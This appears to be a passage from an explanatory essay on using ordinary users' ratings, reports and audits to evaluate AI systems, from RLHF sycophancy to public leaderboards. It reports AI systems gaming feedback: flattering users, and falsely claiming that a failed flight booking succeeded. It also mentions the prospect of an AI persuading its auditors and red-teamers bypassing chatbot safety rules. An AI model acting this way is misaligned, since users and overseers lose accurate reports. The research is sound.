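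Shapira and colleagues prove a more general version of the argument in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). For questions in which the user has stated something false, they compare the average reward for agreeing with the user to the average reward for correcting the mistake. If raters systematically favour agreement, it will earn a higher reward, and training to increase the reward can amplify the tendency to agree. The result is conditional on the raters' bias and does not show how strongly any particular group of raters favours agreement.

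Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured it at successive stages of training in several open models. The models often gave way to users who were wrong even before they were trained as assistants. In SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, most of the later increase came before the stage that trains on preferences between answers. That stage left SmolLM3's sycophancy unchanged and raised Tülu 3's by 7.2 percentage points. A developer who stopped using preferences would therefore still have a sycophantic model, but these results give no reason to expect that using them will cure it.

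A rating can also mislead without flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that users tend to judge an answer soon after reading it, but its harm may appear much later. The woman who asked about ibuprofen might click thumbs-up because the answer was quick and reassuring, then start to bleed a week later. Her rating would train the system to give the same answer again.

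Other ratings are wrong because the user did not see what the system did. Suppose an assistant tries to book a flight, the airline's website returns an error, and the assistant reports that the booking went through. The traveller gives it five stars, then finds out at the airport that there is no booking. The assistant would probably have got a worse rating if it had admitted the error. Models learned to lie in this way when Williams and colleagues trained them on simulated users' ratings. The problem is likely to grow as assistants do longer tasks on their own, because users will see less of the work.

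Average ratings can also hide harm to a small group. If a chatbot gives 98 users sound advice and encourages two others to keep drinking, and all 100 are pleased, its approval rate is 100%.

Defenders of user ratings can reply that nobody has to rely on ratings alone. Suppose a fact-checker gives the correct answer about the restaurant a 9 for accuracy and the flattering one a 4, and the company averages these marks with the user's ratings. The correct answer now scores 7.3 and the flattering one 5.3. For some tasks, the company can check answers automatically, such as by running a program to see whether it works. It can also keep ratings out of training and use them only to choose which conversations its staff should read. Training then doesn't reward the chatbot for pleasing people, and the company can still notice a cluster of complaints about one topic.

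This is a good answer where an independent check exists, but it is weaker for questions such as how to handle a quarrel with a sister, where no fact-checker can supply a score and people may be especially keen to hear that they are right. Staff who choose conversations by their ratings and read only the thumbs-down ones will also miss the flattery that users enjoyed. The second signal may itself be faulty. Williams and colleagues used other models to filter out harmful conversations, which helped in some settings and backfired in others.

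### The limits of lay judgement

The formula assumes that the user can see at least part of an answer's quality, but sometimes she can see almost none of it. Anyone can tell whether a birthday poem is funny, and a cook can test a recipe by making it. However, someone who asks for a summary of a 200-page contract cannot tell whether it omits an important clause without reading the contract, which is the work she wanted to avoid. Even then, she may not have the training to understand the clause. Shekar's participants had the same difficulty with medical answers.

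Teaching people enough to judge is possible but takes a lot of time and effort. Birhane and colleagues describe an "epistemic burden" on everyone in a participatory project, who must learn enough to ask questions and make decisions. The people with the least free time will find this hardest, and they may also be the people a project most needs to hear from.

The problem gets worse if the system can influence its judges. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people to test how persuasive AI is. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who had chatted with an AI about something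 non-political.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. Practising against the AI with a coaching tool did not significantly improve the debaters' results. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

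The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinion moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

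The most troubling result for user feedback is that the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. The correlation was 0.05, so one accounts for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in the other. False claims were also associated as strongly as true ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot. A developer who asked participants "Was this honest?" or "Did you learn something?" would have found out almost nothing about accuracy from their answers.

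Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI system with bad aims could persuade the people who are supposed to audit it, but their experiments did not test this. The systems were instructed to persuade paid volunteers in online surveys about public policy, not about the systems' own reliability. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. An auditor who gives a verdict straight after talking to the system is probably at much greater risk than one who returns to the evidence later.

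The results also don't show that professional evaluators would resist persuasion. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, but it did not disappear. All evaluators need evidence that does not come from the system, such as a test with known answers.

The best defence of lay judgement is that people can judge what a system does to their lives without understanding how it works. A claimant knows that her payment stopped and she could not pay the rent, and a patient knows that nobody called back after an automated system classed his chest pain as minor. Dewey made much the same point against Lippmann. The Denver residents did not need training in economics to explain what they would lose without the local stores.

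However, people can report only the effects they notice. A user of the skin-cancer classifier may never learn that it missed a tumour. People who do notice an effect may not know what caused it. The claimant's payment could have stopped because of the software, a clerk's error or a change in the law.

A persuasive or flattering system might even change how people describe its effects. If a chatbot convinces a man that a quarrel was entirely his sister's fault, he may report that it helped him, even though he and his sister no longer speak. His report that they no longer speak is better evidence of the chatbot's effect than his opinion of its advice. Developers who want to learn from lay users should therefore ask what happened to them, and when, before asking whether they thought the system was good.

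## Whether ordinary users find failures that developers miss

The argument from knowledge requires that users find serious faults that competent professional testing misses, and that checking their reports is worth the effort. A proper test would give lay people and experts the same system and the same amount of time, then check every report. Suppose the experts find 20 real faults and the lay people find 15, including 10 that the experts also found. The lay people have found five faults that the experts missed, even though the experts found more overall. If the lay people sent in 60 reports, someone had to check 12 reports for each new fault.

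It also matters why the experts missed those five faults. They may have tested for that kind of fault with a poor test, or they may never have thought to look for it, in which case talking with users beforehand might have been enough. Researchers have mostly studied lay testers on their own, so the evidence on both possibilities is patchy, and much of it predates current chatbots.

### Systems that experts had already tested

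Lam, Gordon and colleagues came closest to making this comparison in *End-User Audits* (2022). They chose a program that experts had already audited, Perspective API, which scores online comments for toxicity (roughly, how abusive they are). Earlier research had found, for example, that it gave higher toxicity scores to some text involving race, according to AVID's *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*. Lam and colleagues recruited 17 people without technical training to audit it again with IndieLabel, a web tool they had built.

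Suppose one such auditor moderates a forum for gay men. He has noticed that the software keeps holding back friendly comments in which members call themselves "queer", a word that was once mainly an insult. Following the procedure in Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), he could turn this suspicion into a documented pattern:

1. He rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The tool picks comments from across the range, with extra ones near the line between toxic and acceptable.
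2. In about 30 seconds, the tool trains a model to predict how he would rate a much larger set of comments. It can do this from so few ratings because it also has the individual ratings of the people who labelled Perspective API's training data, and can draw on those whose judgements resemble his.
3. He enters "queer" as a topic, and the tool charts where his predicted ratings differ from Perspective API's scores. Say 200 comments contain the word. Perspective API calls 120 of them toxic, but the tool predicts that he would call only 30 of those toxic, which leaves 90 disagreements.
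4. He reads some of the 90, selects examples and notes why each is harmless.
5. He sends the report to the developer.

The predictions let the user audit several topics in about half an hour, when he might otherwise have to rate thousands of comments himself. But the 90 disagreements are partly guesses about what he thinks, so he should check a random sample of them. If he reads 30 and actually disagrees with Perspective API on 24 (80%), he can estimate that it wrongly flags, by his standards, about 72 of the 200 comments (80% of 90).

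The 17 participants found the same kinds of problem as the experts had. They also found that Perspective API was too lenient on veiled hatred that reinforces a stigma, and too strict on slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Stanford HAI says expert auditors had been unaware of some of the topics the participants explored, but Lam and colleagues call the extra problems only "underreported", so some experts may have known about them. The experts had also carried out their audits earlier, for their own purposes. The comparison shows that lay people can add to experts' findings, but not that they would find more than experts with the same tool and the same half-hour.

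Participants sometimes disagreed with one another. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when a commenter used it to insult someone, while others thought it should never be allowed in their community. No check can settle which of them raised a false alarm, because they disagree only about what the software should do.

Twitter's cropping software is a clearer example of a fault that experts tested for and missed. The company had audited the software for bias before users noticed the problem (*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, 2021). *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) describes how one user then tested for the bias systematically, by writing a program to post pictures of a Black man and a white man with a blank image between them. Researchers later measured how unequally the model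 treated racial and gender groups. Twitter acknowledged shortcomings in its original testing and removed the algorithm in May 2021.

It is less clear that ordinary users deserve the credit. Li and colleagues collected 17,984 tweets about this and three similar controversies. They sorted 1,800 by hand according to what each contributed, then trained a classifier to sort the rest. The table shows the results for two of the four cases.

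| What the tweet did | Twitter's cropping (11,323 tweets) | Apple Card (2,408 tweets) |
|---|---|---|
| Reacted emotionally | 69% | Under 1% |
| Offered evidence | 10% | 4% |
| Put the case in a wider context | 8% | 11% |
| Suggested an explanation or a test | 6% | Under 1% |
| Passed on news or brought in other people | 5% | 85% |

About 10,000 people tweeted about the cropping, and 94% of them did so only once. Only around 1,100 tweets offered evidence. Seven of the ten people who tweeted most had a research or technical background, so they were outsiders to Twitter but not ordinary users. Li and colleagues think the many single tweets helped mainly by attracting journalists' attention.

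In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson tweeted that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Others, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, described similar experiences, and New York's financial regulator announced an investigation within days. About a year and a half later, the regulator reported finding no illegal discrimination against women and blamed poor management of the card's launch. One journalist argued that the regulator's methods were inadequate.

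The couple's credit limits did differ, but users could not easily test why. Each test required a married couple and a credit application that might affect their credit ratings. Users of Portrait AI, an app that redraws photographs as 18th-century European paintings, could see at once that it made people of colour look white. The app's developers now acknowledge in its description that its training portraits were mostly of Europeans. Li and colleagues chose prominent cases, so their collection cannot show how often users' suspicions are right.

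### Where lay people think of looking

*Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) studied how people decide what to test. The researchers watched 23 people from varied backgrounds each search Google Images for subjects on which the researchers expected biased results. A search for weddings, for instance, returned mostly Western ceremonies. Participants usually spotted the biases the researchers expected, and sometimes others, such as the absence of disabled people from the wedding pictures. The study compared participants' findings with the researchers' expectations, which may differ from what Google's own testers knew.

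Participants drew largely on their own lives when they had to think of new searches. A computer science student guessed that "computer scientist" would return mostly men. Another participant searched for a maid after remembering *The Help*, a film about Black maids. One person expected pictures of cooking to show mostly women but found no such bias. People also judged the same results differently. One thought the pictures of a "beautiful woman" represented every race, while others saw too little variety.

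If people draw on their own experience to look for failures, the failures a panel misses depend on who is on it. None of the study's volunteers described themselves as very conservative, so they may have overlooked political biases that a very conservative person would have noticed.

For the next two weeks, participants kept a diary of possible algorithmic harms. They submitted 160 reports, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching. In 77 of them, the participant described the problem as both harmful and caused by an algorithm. Some of those 77 may be mistaken, and some of the other 83 may describe real algorithmic harms without explaining them. Participants also had reasons to report freely, since they earned $5 per report, up to $30, and the researchers encouraged them to send in cases they were unsure about.

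Small groups then reviewed some of the reports and found weaknesses. In one report, a user complained that a search for pretty ear piercings had returned only pictures of white women, and a reviewer wondered whether the pictures came from a company's advertisement. Another group considered a complaint that YouTube kept recommending videos aimed at men to someone learning game design. Before deciding, the group wanted to know the person's search history, age and gender, and whether the person had used private browsing. Lay groups can therefore filter out some false alarms before an expert sees them, although this takes time. The first group found 11 reports too many for one session, and later groups received six.

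A British project that began in 2024 asks lay people to do more of an auditor's job, including deciding how to measure a harm. *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes three workshops on SPARRA, a tool Scotland's health service uses to predict who will need emergency hospital admission within a year. The organisers chose 12 people from 96 volunteers, favouring under-represented groups, and drew up a list of seven harms from the problems these people raised. The harm participants judged most important was that inaccurate scores for patients with few resources could delay their diagnoses.

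They found it much harder to say how to measure this. One idea was to check whether the average SPARRA score of patients with few resources matched the average for everyone else. But an accurate system could fail that test. If 20% of poorer patients and 10% of others will need emergency care, their average scores should differ. A system that gave both groups an average of 15% would pass but underestimate the risk to poorer patients. The existing data also didn't allow the comparison, because SPARRA's records did not include income or employment.

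The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) gives the project's fuller results, from 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents. The participants examined SPARRA and a prototype that helps psychologists assess the bond between young children and their caregivers. They identified potential problems easily and asked to record benefits too. They also wanted a third verdict, besides pass and fail, for effects that were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Step-by-step prompts and examples of existing measures made measurement less daunting.

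Eva Fringi, one of the researchers, says that participants sometimes raised issues that the developers did not seem to have considered. This is encouraging, but the developers may have considered an issue and dismissed it without saying so, and a harm that someone can imagine may never happen to a patient. Experts had already assessed SPARRA's performance and fairness, and the participants added a list of further issues that someone would still have to test.

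### Users who notice flattery

People also notice faults when nobody has asked them to look. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied discussions of sycophancy on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum. They searched for 73 related words and phrases and collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from the second half of 2025. Users had noticed sycophancy in four main ways:

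- They recognised stock praise, such as a reply that began by calling an ordinary question phenomenal.
- They tested the chatbot on something they already knew. One user pitched deliberately weak ideas for a start-up, and it supported every one.
- They compared its answer with a book, a web search, another company's chatbot or an earlier version of ChatGPT.
- They asked about the same thing in different ways and found that the answer changed to suit the wording.

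Praise is the weakest of these signs, since a correct answer can begin with a compliment and a sycophantic one can agree without any. The other methods give the user something to check the answer against, though comparing chatbots is the least reliable of them because two chatbots may share a mistake. Researchers use similar methods when they compare a model's answers with known facts or measure its consistency. The Reddit users worked out sensible tests for themselves, but researchers were already studying sycophancy, so the users did not discover a fault that experts had missed.

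Users could add an account of how ChatGPT affected them. One person with health anxiety wrote that it kept the anxiety going by supplying statistics about illnesses on request without questioning why they wanted them. Another worried that people were withdrawing from friends because the chatbot kept telling them they were right. A test that only checks whether the statistics are accurate would miss the first problem, and a test of single answers would probably miss the second.

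Some users responded to the chatbot's flattery by telling it to adopt a different persona or by phrasing their requests as commands. Users who solve the problem this way may see no need to report it. Others welcomed the affirmation, especially people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation. A developer might therefore receive complaints about a behaviour from some users and requests for more of it from others. The search found people who were already discussing flattery, so the study does not measure how many users never notice it.

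### Tests of chatbots and the missing comparison

The best-known public test of chatbots took place in 2023 at DEF CON, a hackers' conference. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 2,000 people, including students, researchers and hackers, tried to provoke failures in chatbots from companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI. They got around safety rules and obtained instructions for illegal activities. These were real failures, but many of the testers were not ordinary users, and the number of participants does not show how many of the failures were new to the companies.

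WeAudit is a platform for ordinary users to audit AI image generators. They examine the pictures, reflect on possible harms and write reports, then discuss and verify what others have found. Park and colleagues say that during a field study of several weeks, users found subtle failures that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Professionals who read the reports thought they could act on them.

More recent projects focus on particular communities. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), researchers designed audit tools with educators in Hawai'i. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system that collects a community's everyday conversations with language models, along with what each user wanted and whether they thought the model had succeeded.

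None of these studies gave lay people and experts the same system and the same time, then checked everything each group reported. *Beyond Bias Detection*, a study of non-experts auditing public-sector AI, acknowledges that little is known about how they can do it. The main evidence that users find faults experts have looked for and missed comes from Twitter's cropping software, where many of the leading users had technical training. There is more support for the weaker claim that users look for different faults than experts do, as IndieLabel's participants did, along with those in the studies by DeVos and colleagues and the Glasgow team. A fault that nobody thought to test for can still do serious harm, so the weaker claim is enough to justify asking users what to test, but not replacing expert testers with them.

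Park and colleagues ran a controlled experiment, but it compared lay testers with and without AI help, not lay testers with developers. The 71 participants were students, most of whom had never tried to make an AI system misbehave. They looked for faults in a shopping chatbot for 12 minutes on their own and 12 minutes with an AI assistant that suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. Half did the unaided round first. They succeeded in 11 of 248 attempts (4%) on their own and 51 of 310 (16%) with help. Thirty-five participants found no faults in either round.

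Together, the unaided students still tried every kind of attack on the researchers' list, although some kinds occurred to only two students. This supports the idea that a varied crowd will try many kinds of attack even when most of its members find nothing. The assistant's suggestions gave each student more ideas, but six students said they started to imitate its style or felt constrained by it.

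The assistant also produced many doubtful findings. It flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 attempts, so at least 224 of its flags were on attempts that the researchers did not count as successful. Some of these may have been real faults other than the one the student was trying to provoke, but several students complained that the assistant flagged harmless answers. Students still chose the same type of failure as the assistant in 264 of the 275 cases, and submitted 150 of 160 reports without changing its draft. Such reports mostly give developers the assistant's assessment, with little of the independent judgement that lay testers are supposed to contribute.

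## How scattered reports become evidence about a system

The woman's report about warfarin and ibuprofen can't show whether the chatbot makes this mistake once in a million conversations or every time, or whether some groups of people encounter it more often than others. To find out, someone has to combine many reports about the same system.

### Reporting, aggregation and action

Dai and colleagues call this aggregated individual reporting. It involves a system being evaluated, an affected population whose members may report on the system, and an administrator who collects the reports. The affected population can include people other than users. For a chatbot, it might include users' families, who may notice a change in someone before that person does. The choice of administrator largely determines what can happen after the reports are collected.

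| Who collects the reports | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | OpenAI, for ChatGPT | Knows when it changed the system, and can repair it | Can ignore or hide the results |
| An organisation that uses the system | A hospital, for software that writes up appointments | Can change how its staff use the software, and press the developer | Cannot repair the software itself |
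| An outsider | A charity, for a bank's loan algorithm | Can go to the press or the courts | Knows little beyond the reports, and may run out of money |

People report specific experiences, an administrator combines the reports to describe how the system behaves, and certain results lead to action. For example, a hospital might plan to warn its staff and tell the supplier if reports show that its software often makes errors with medicines that patients take on a schedule.

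Reports must all be about the same system to serve as evidence about it. The public AI Incident Database consists mostly of news stories, which can be about any AI system, so it cannot be used to measure how often a particular chatbot fails. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public reporting scheme for AI in mainstream use that met their definition.

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) has collected reports of side effects for decades. It accepts them from patients and requires them from health professionals and manufacturers. Analysts look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, rather than acting on any single report, and then investigate whether the vaccine is the cause.

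The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by contrast, forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Customers get an answer, unlike many chatbot users, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from analyzing the complaints as a group. Academics have found troubling patterns in the same complaints, so the bureau had evidence it could have used.

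Aviation safety reporting is closer to the vaccine system, because its main purpose is to find patterns that call for new procedures. But pilots and air traffic controllers are trained to know what a normal flight looks like, whereas chatbot users often can't recognise a wrong answer. Health authorities also know roughly how many people of each age have had a vaccine, while outsiders who collect reports about a chatbot usually don't know how many people use it or who they are.

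Combining reports can reveal patterns that no single user could see. In 2020 and 2021, the non-profit Mozilla asked volunteers to flag YouTube recommendations they regretted watching. It found that the problem was worst for people who did not speak English.

### When some people report more than others

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users write to it in Polish, and they file 24 of the 120 reports of bad legal advice. If all users were equally likely to get bad advice and to report it, Polish speakers would file about 12. The number would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(120 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 3.3. So 24 is about 3.65 standard deviations above the expected number, and chance alone would produce an excess this large less than once in a thousand times.

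But perhaps Polish speakers get bad advice no more often than anyone else and are twice as likely to report it. We would then expect them to file 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or 18.2%, of the 120 reports, which is about 22. The 24 they filed is only half a standard deviation above that, too small a difference to suggest that they get bad advice more often.

Collecting more reports would not solve this problem. If Polish speakers filed 240 of 1,200 reports, the administrator could be confident that their share of reports was about 20%, but still wouldn't know whether they had encountered more problems or were more likely to report them.

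Differences in reporting can also hide a real fault. If Polish speakers get bad advice twice as often as others but are half as likely to report it, they will file about 12 of the 120 reports, which is what the administrator would expect if nothing were wrong.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, show what an administrator can still conclude without knowing the reporting rates. Their rule is:

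a group's rate of harm, relative to the average ≥ β / b

Here β is how over-represented the group is among the reports, and b is an upper limit on the group's number of reports per case of harm, relative to the average for all users. Suppose a test establishes that Polish speakers file at least 1.75 times as many reports as their share of users would predict. If they file at most 1.25 times the average number of reports per case of harm, they suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average (1.75 / 1.25). If they might file 1.75 times the average number, the rule shows only that their rate of harm is at least average, so the reports are no evidence of a disparity.

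The administrator has to get b from somewhere other than the reports. They could survey a random sample of users, including people who never complained, and compare how many in each group had a bad answer with how many reported it. This would work only for faults that users notice. The administrator also has to know each group's share of all users. A bank has this information about its loan applicants, but a chatbot company may not know its users' ages or ethnic backgrounds.

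### Checking as the reports arrive

An administrator who waits a year before analysing the reports may leave a dangerous fault in place for months, but checking every week increases the risk of a false alarm. A standard statistical test with a 5% risk of a false alarm has that risk each time someone runs it. If the administrator tests each week's reports separately, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 weeks is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the administrator instead rechecks the growing total, the risk rises more slowly, because each check shares most of its data with the one before. A false alarm still becomes almost certain if the checks go on for long enough.

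A sequential test avoids this by limiting the risk over all the checks together. One of the tests in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* works like a series of bets. The administrator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that Polish speakers file no more than 10% of the reports. At the largest stake the test allows, each report from a Polish speaker multiplies the money by 1.9, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If Polish speakers file exactly 10% of reports, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the bet is fair.

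In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20, however long the game lasts. The administrator can therefore check the balance after every report and raise the alarm if it reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

In the example, 24 reports from Polish speakers and 96 from others turn $1 into about $198. That is easily enough if the administrator is watching only one group. With ten groups, each needs $200 to keep the overall risk at 5%, so the evidence falls just short. If the administrator bets against a share of 18.2%, to allow for Polish speakers reporting twice as readily, even the best fixed stake turns $1 into $1.14.

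Dai and colleagues tried their tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after covid-19 vaccination. They fed in the reports in order of arrival and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. To allow for differences in reporting, they looked for groups that filed more than twice their share. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later research confirmed that young men were the group most at risk.

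This is a good result, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. They selected the reports that mentioned myocarditis, and they suggest that doctors' early case studies would have prompted an administrator to do the same.

In their second, harder trial, the researchers simulated reports from people refused a mortgage, because nobody had collected real ones. They used data on 2019 applications to three large American lenders, and looked for groups in which lenders often refused applicants with healthy finances. There were 115 groups, and the speed of the betting test depended heavily on who complained and on how much over-representation the test required.

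| Over-representation required | Reports needed if applicants with healthy finances complain most | Reports needed if they complain least |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the group's share | 638 | 403 |
| 1.8 times the group's share | 16,425 | 4,629 |

The betting test still picked out groups that lenders had treated much worse than average. A quicker, approximate test was less dependable. In one setting, the applicants with the weakest finances complained most. There, the test flagged groups after an average of 271 reports and correctly identified who was complaining, but those groups had a rate of unjustified refusals only 5% above average.

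### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

These tests count reports under headings chosen in advance, such as "myocarditis". Complaints about a chatbot can be about anything, so the administrator also needs a way to discover the headings. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysing 137,154 posts by 89,346 users on Reddit's ChatGPT forum from December 2022 to November 2025. About half of each day's posts came from first-time posters, so a few enthusiasts did not dominate the results.

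The researchers extracted topics and tracked them as follows:

1. They turned each post into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. They trained a small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct these lists from 128 recurring features, using only four features for each post. This restriction encourages the network to find distinct topics.
3. A language model gave each feature a name, such as "using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy".
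4. The researchers removed 42 features that were too general, too rare or outside their focus, and the language model marked which of the other 86 applied to each post.
5. They plotted each feature's share of daily posts, smoothed over 30 days, and fitted straight lines that could change slope only on the dates of 12 major releases. They counted a change of slope as stable if it appeared in at least half of 100 random resamples of the posts.

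Most of the results show people getting used to a new product. In January 2023, 61% of requests for help were for guidance or instructions on how to use ChatGPT. By November 2025 that share had fallen to 26%, while reports that something wasn't working as expected had risen from 17% to 32% of requests.

Posts about emotional reliance on ChatGPT followed a different course. Those about using it for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of all posts in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about feeling attached to it rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both shares turned upwards on 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. Only 364 posts were about both topics, out of 2,253 about therapy and 2,926 about attachment. People who wrote about therapy were more likely than other posters to mention privacy, and those who wrote about attachment were more likely to have given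 ChatGPT a name.

The researchers then asked how early someone could have noticed the change. Their monitoring method, PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation), runs two kinds of sequential test on new posts. One checks whether the current features still describe the posts well and signals when the network needs retraining, which happened only three times after March 2023. The other checks whether a chosen topic has grown more than 5% above its past level. The earliest alert for therapy came on 29 October 2024, about six months before an update that made GPT-4o flatter users drew wide attention to the model's behaviour.

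That date makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers chose the therapy topic by hand, knowing that it would grow. With the features from March 2023, the method never raised an alert, because those features described later posts about therapy too poorly. Tracking a broader topic, medical and psychological advice, would have delayed the alert. The subject was also already known in October 2024. OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance as a possible concern that August, and some news outlets were covering chatbots as therapists by the end of the year. PuLSE could have added evidence that the use was growing, which anecdotes could not provide.

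The posts also can't show how many people relied on ChatGPT emotionally. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated. Dai thinks the forum's posters broadly reflected ChatGPT's users in this period, but the researchers had no data on actual use. People post about what seems new or upsetting, so a topic can grow because more people are willing to discuss it. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 406 of 1,332 posts complaining about the change (30.5%) involved emotional engagement. OpenAI's researchers had classed only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as being about companionship or social and emotional issues. The gap may mean that emotionally engaged users felt the change most strongly, or that they were more willing to complain, which is the same problem as with the Polish speakers.

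The researchers do not claim that GPT-4o caused the rise. OpenAI had given ChatGPT memory of past conversations in April 2024 and released an advanced voice mode in July, and either might have encouraged attachment. More posts about therapy also do not show that harm increased. About a fifth of the posts about therapy alone also described a personal experience of ChatGPT's positive impact. Developers can use PuLSE to learn that people are using a system in a new way, but someone still has to find out whether that use is good for those people.

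Raw counts of complaints would be even harder to interpret, because online forums differ in mood. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI. Of the posts it classified by attitude to a model, 38% were negative and 20% positive. For OpenAI, the negative share rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, while for Anthropic it fell from 49% to 27% over two years. Comparing the same forum before and after a release is therefore safer than comparing one company's forum with another's. Even then, the model's quality may not be what changed the mood. After the release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, posts became much more negative, but they combined praise for its engineering with worries about censorship and access.

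### Votes and leaderboards

People submit reports and forum posts on their own initiative, whereas Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) asks its visitors to compare models. A visitor types a question and chooses between answers from two unnamed models, and the site ranks models by these votes.

It uses the Bradley-Terry model instead of counting wins, because some AI models face stronger opponents than others. Bradley-Terry gives each AI model a strength score and predicts votes with the same formula that turns a reward model's scores into a probability.

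Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 60 of 100. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, in each case. Under the Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply, so the odds that A beats C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or a probability of 2.25 / 3.25, about 69%. The site can therefore rank A against C even if no visitor has compared them. On the usual scale for such scores, a 60% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 70 points.

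This calculation assumes that every model has a single level of strength. If A writes better code than C but worse letters, its chance of beating C depends on what visitors ask. If most voters prefer flattery, neither this calculation nor averaging ratings can correct for that preference.

Another assumption is that the published scores are a fair sample of the scores models earned. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score they liked best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

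To show why this matters, they entered the same model twice without telling the site. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. A company that published only the higher score would have gained several places by luck. Entering more copies would raise the expected top score further. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score among 27 identical copies will be about 20 points too high on average.

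Arena replied that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection that a company can publish whichever copy scored higher by chance. Arena's better point is that the advantage from luck shrinks as new votes come in. It estimates that a company that tested 50 versions would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and less as more visitors voted. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports much larger gains, but they come from a simulation and are hard to rely on. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points from 10 versions in one place, and at about 50 from 20 in another. Arena pointed out that such figures depend on how much the researchers let the simulated versions differ.

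New votes do not remove the advantage if the versions really differ. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Arena argued that a good benchmark should help companies find their best version. But the best version on Arena is the one visitors like most, which may not be the most accurate. The Llama 4 entry is an example of this danger. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters, according to a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Arena then added the version that Meta had released to the public.

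Companies can also learn from the votes and questions they collect. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. When the researchers included such data in a model's training, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result does not show that the same training would raise a model's score on the live site.

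Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), a model that a company tested privately gets a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on it after its public release. Arena also publishes a list of the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 models had quietly stopped appearing, although the site had officially retired only 47. But companies may still test several versions and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had wanted the site to publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three versions at a time.

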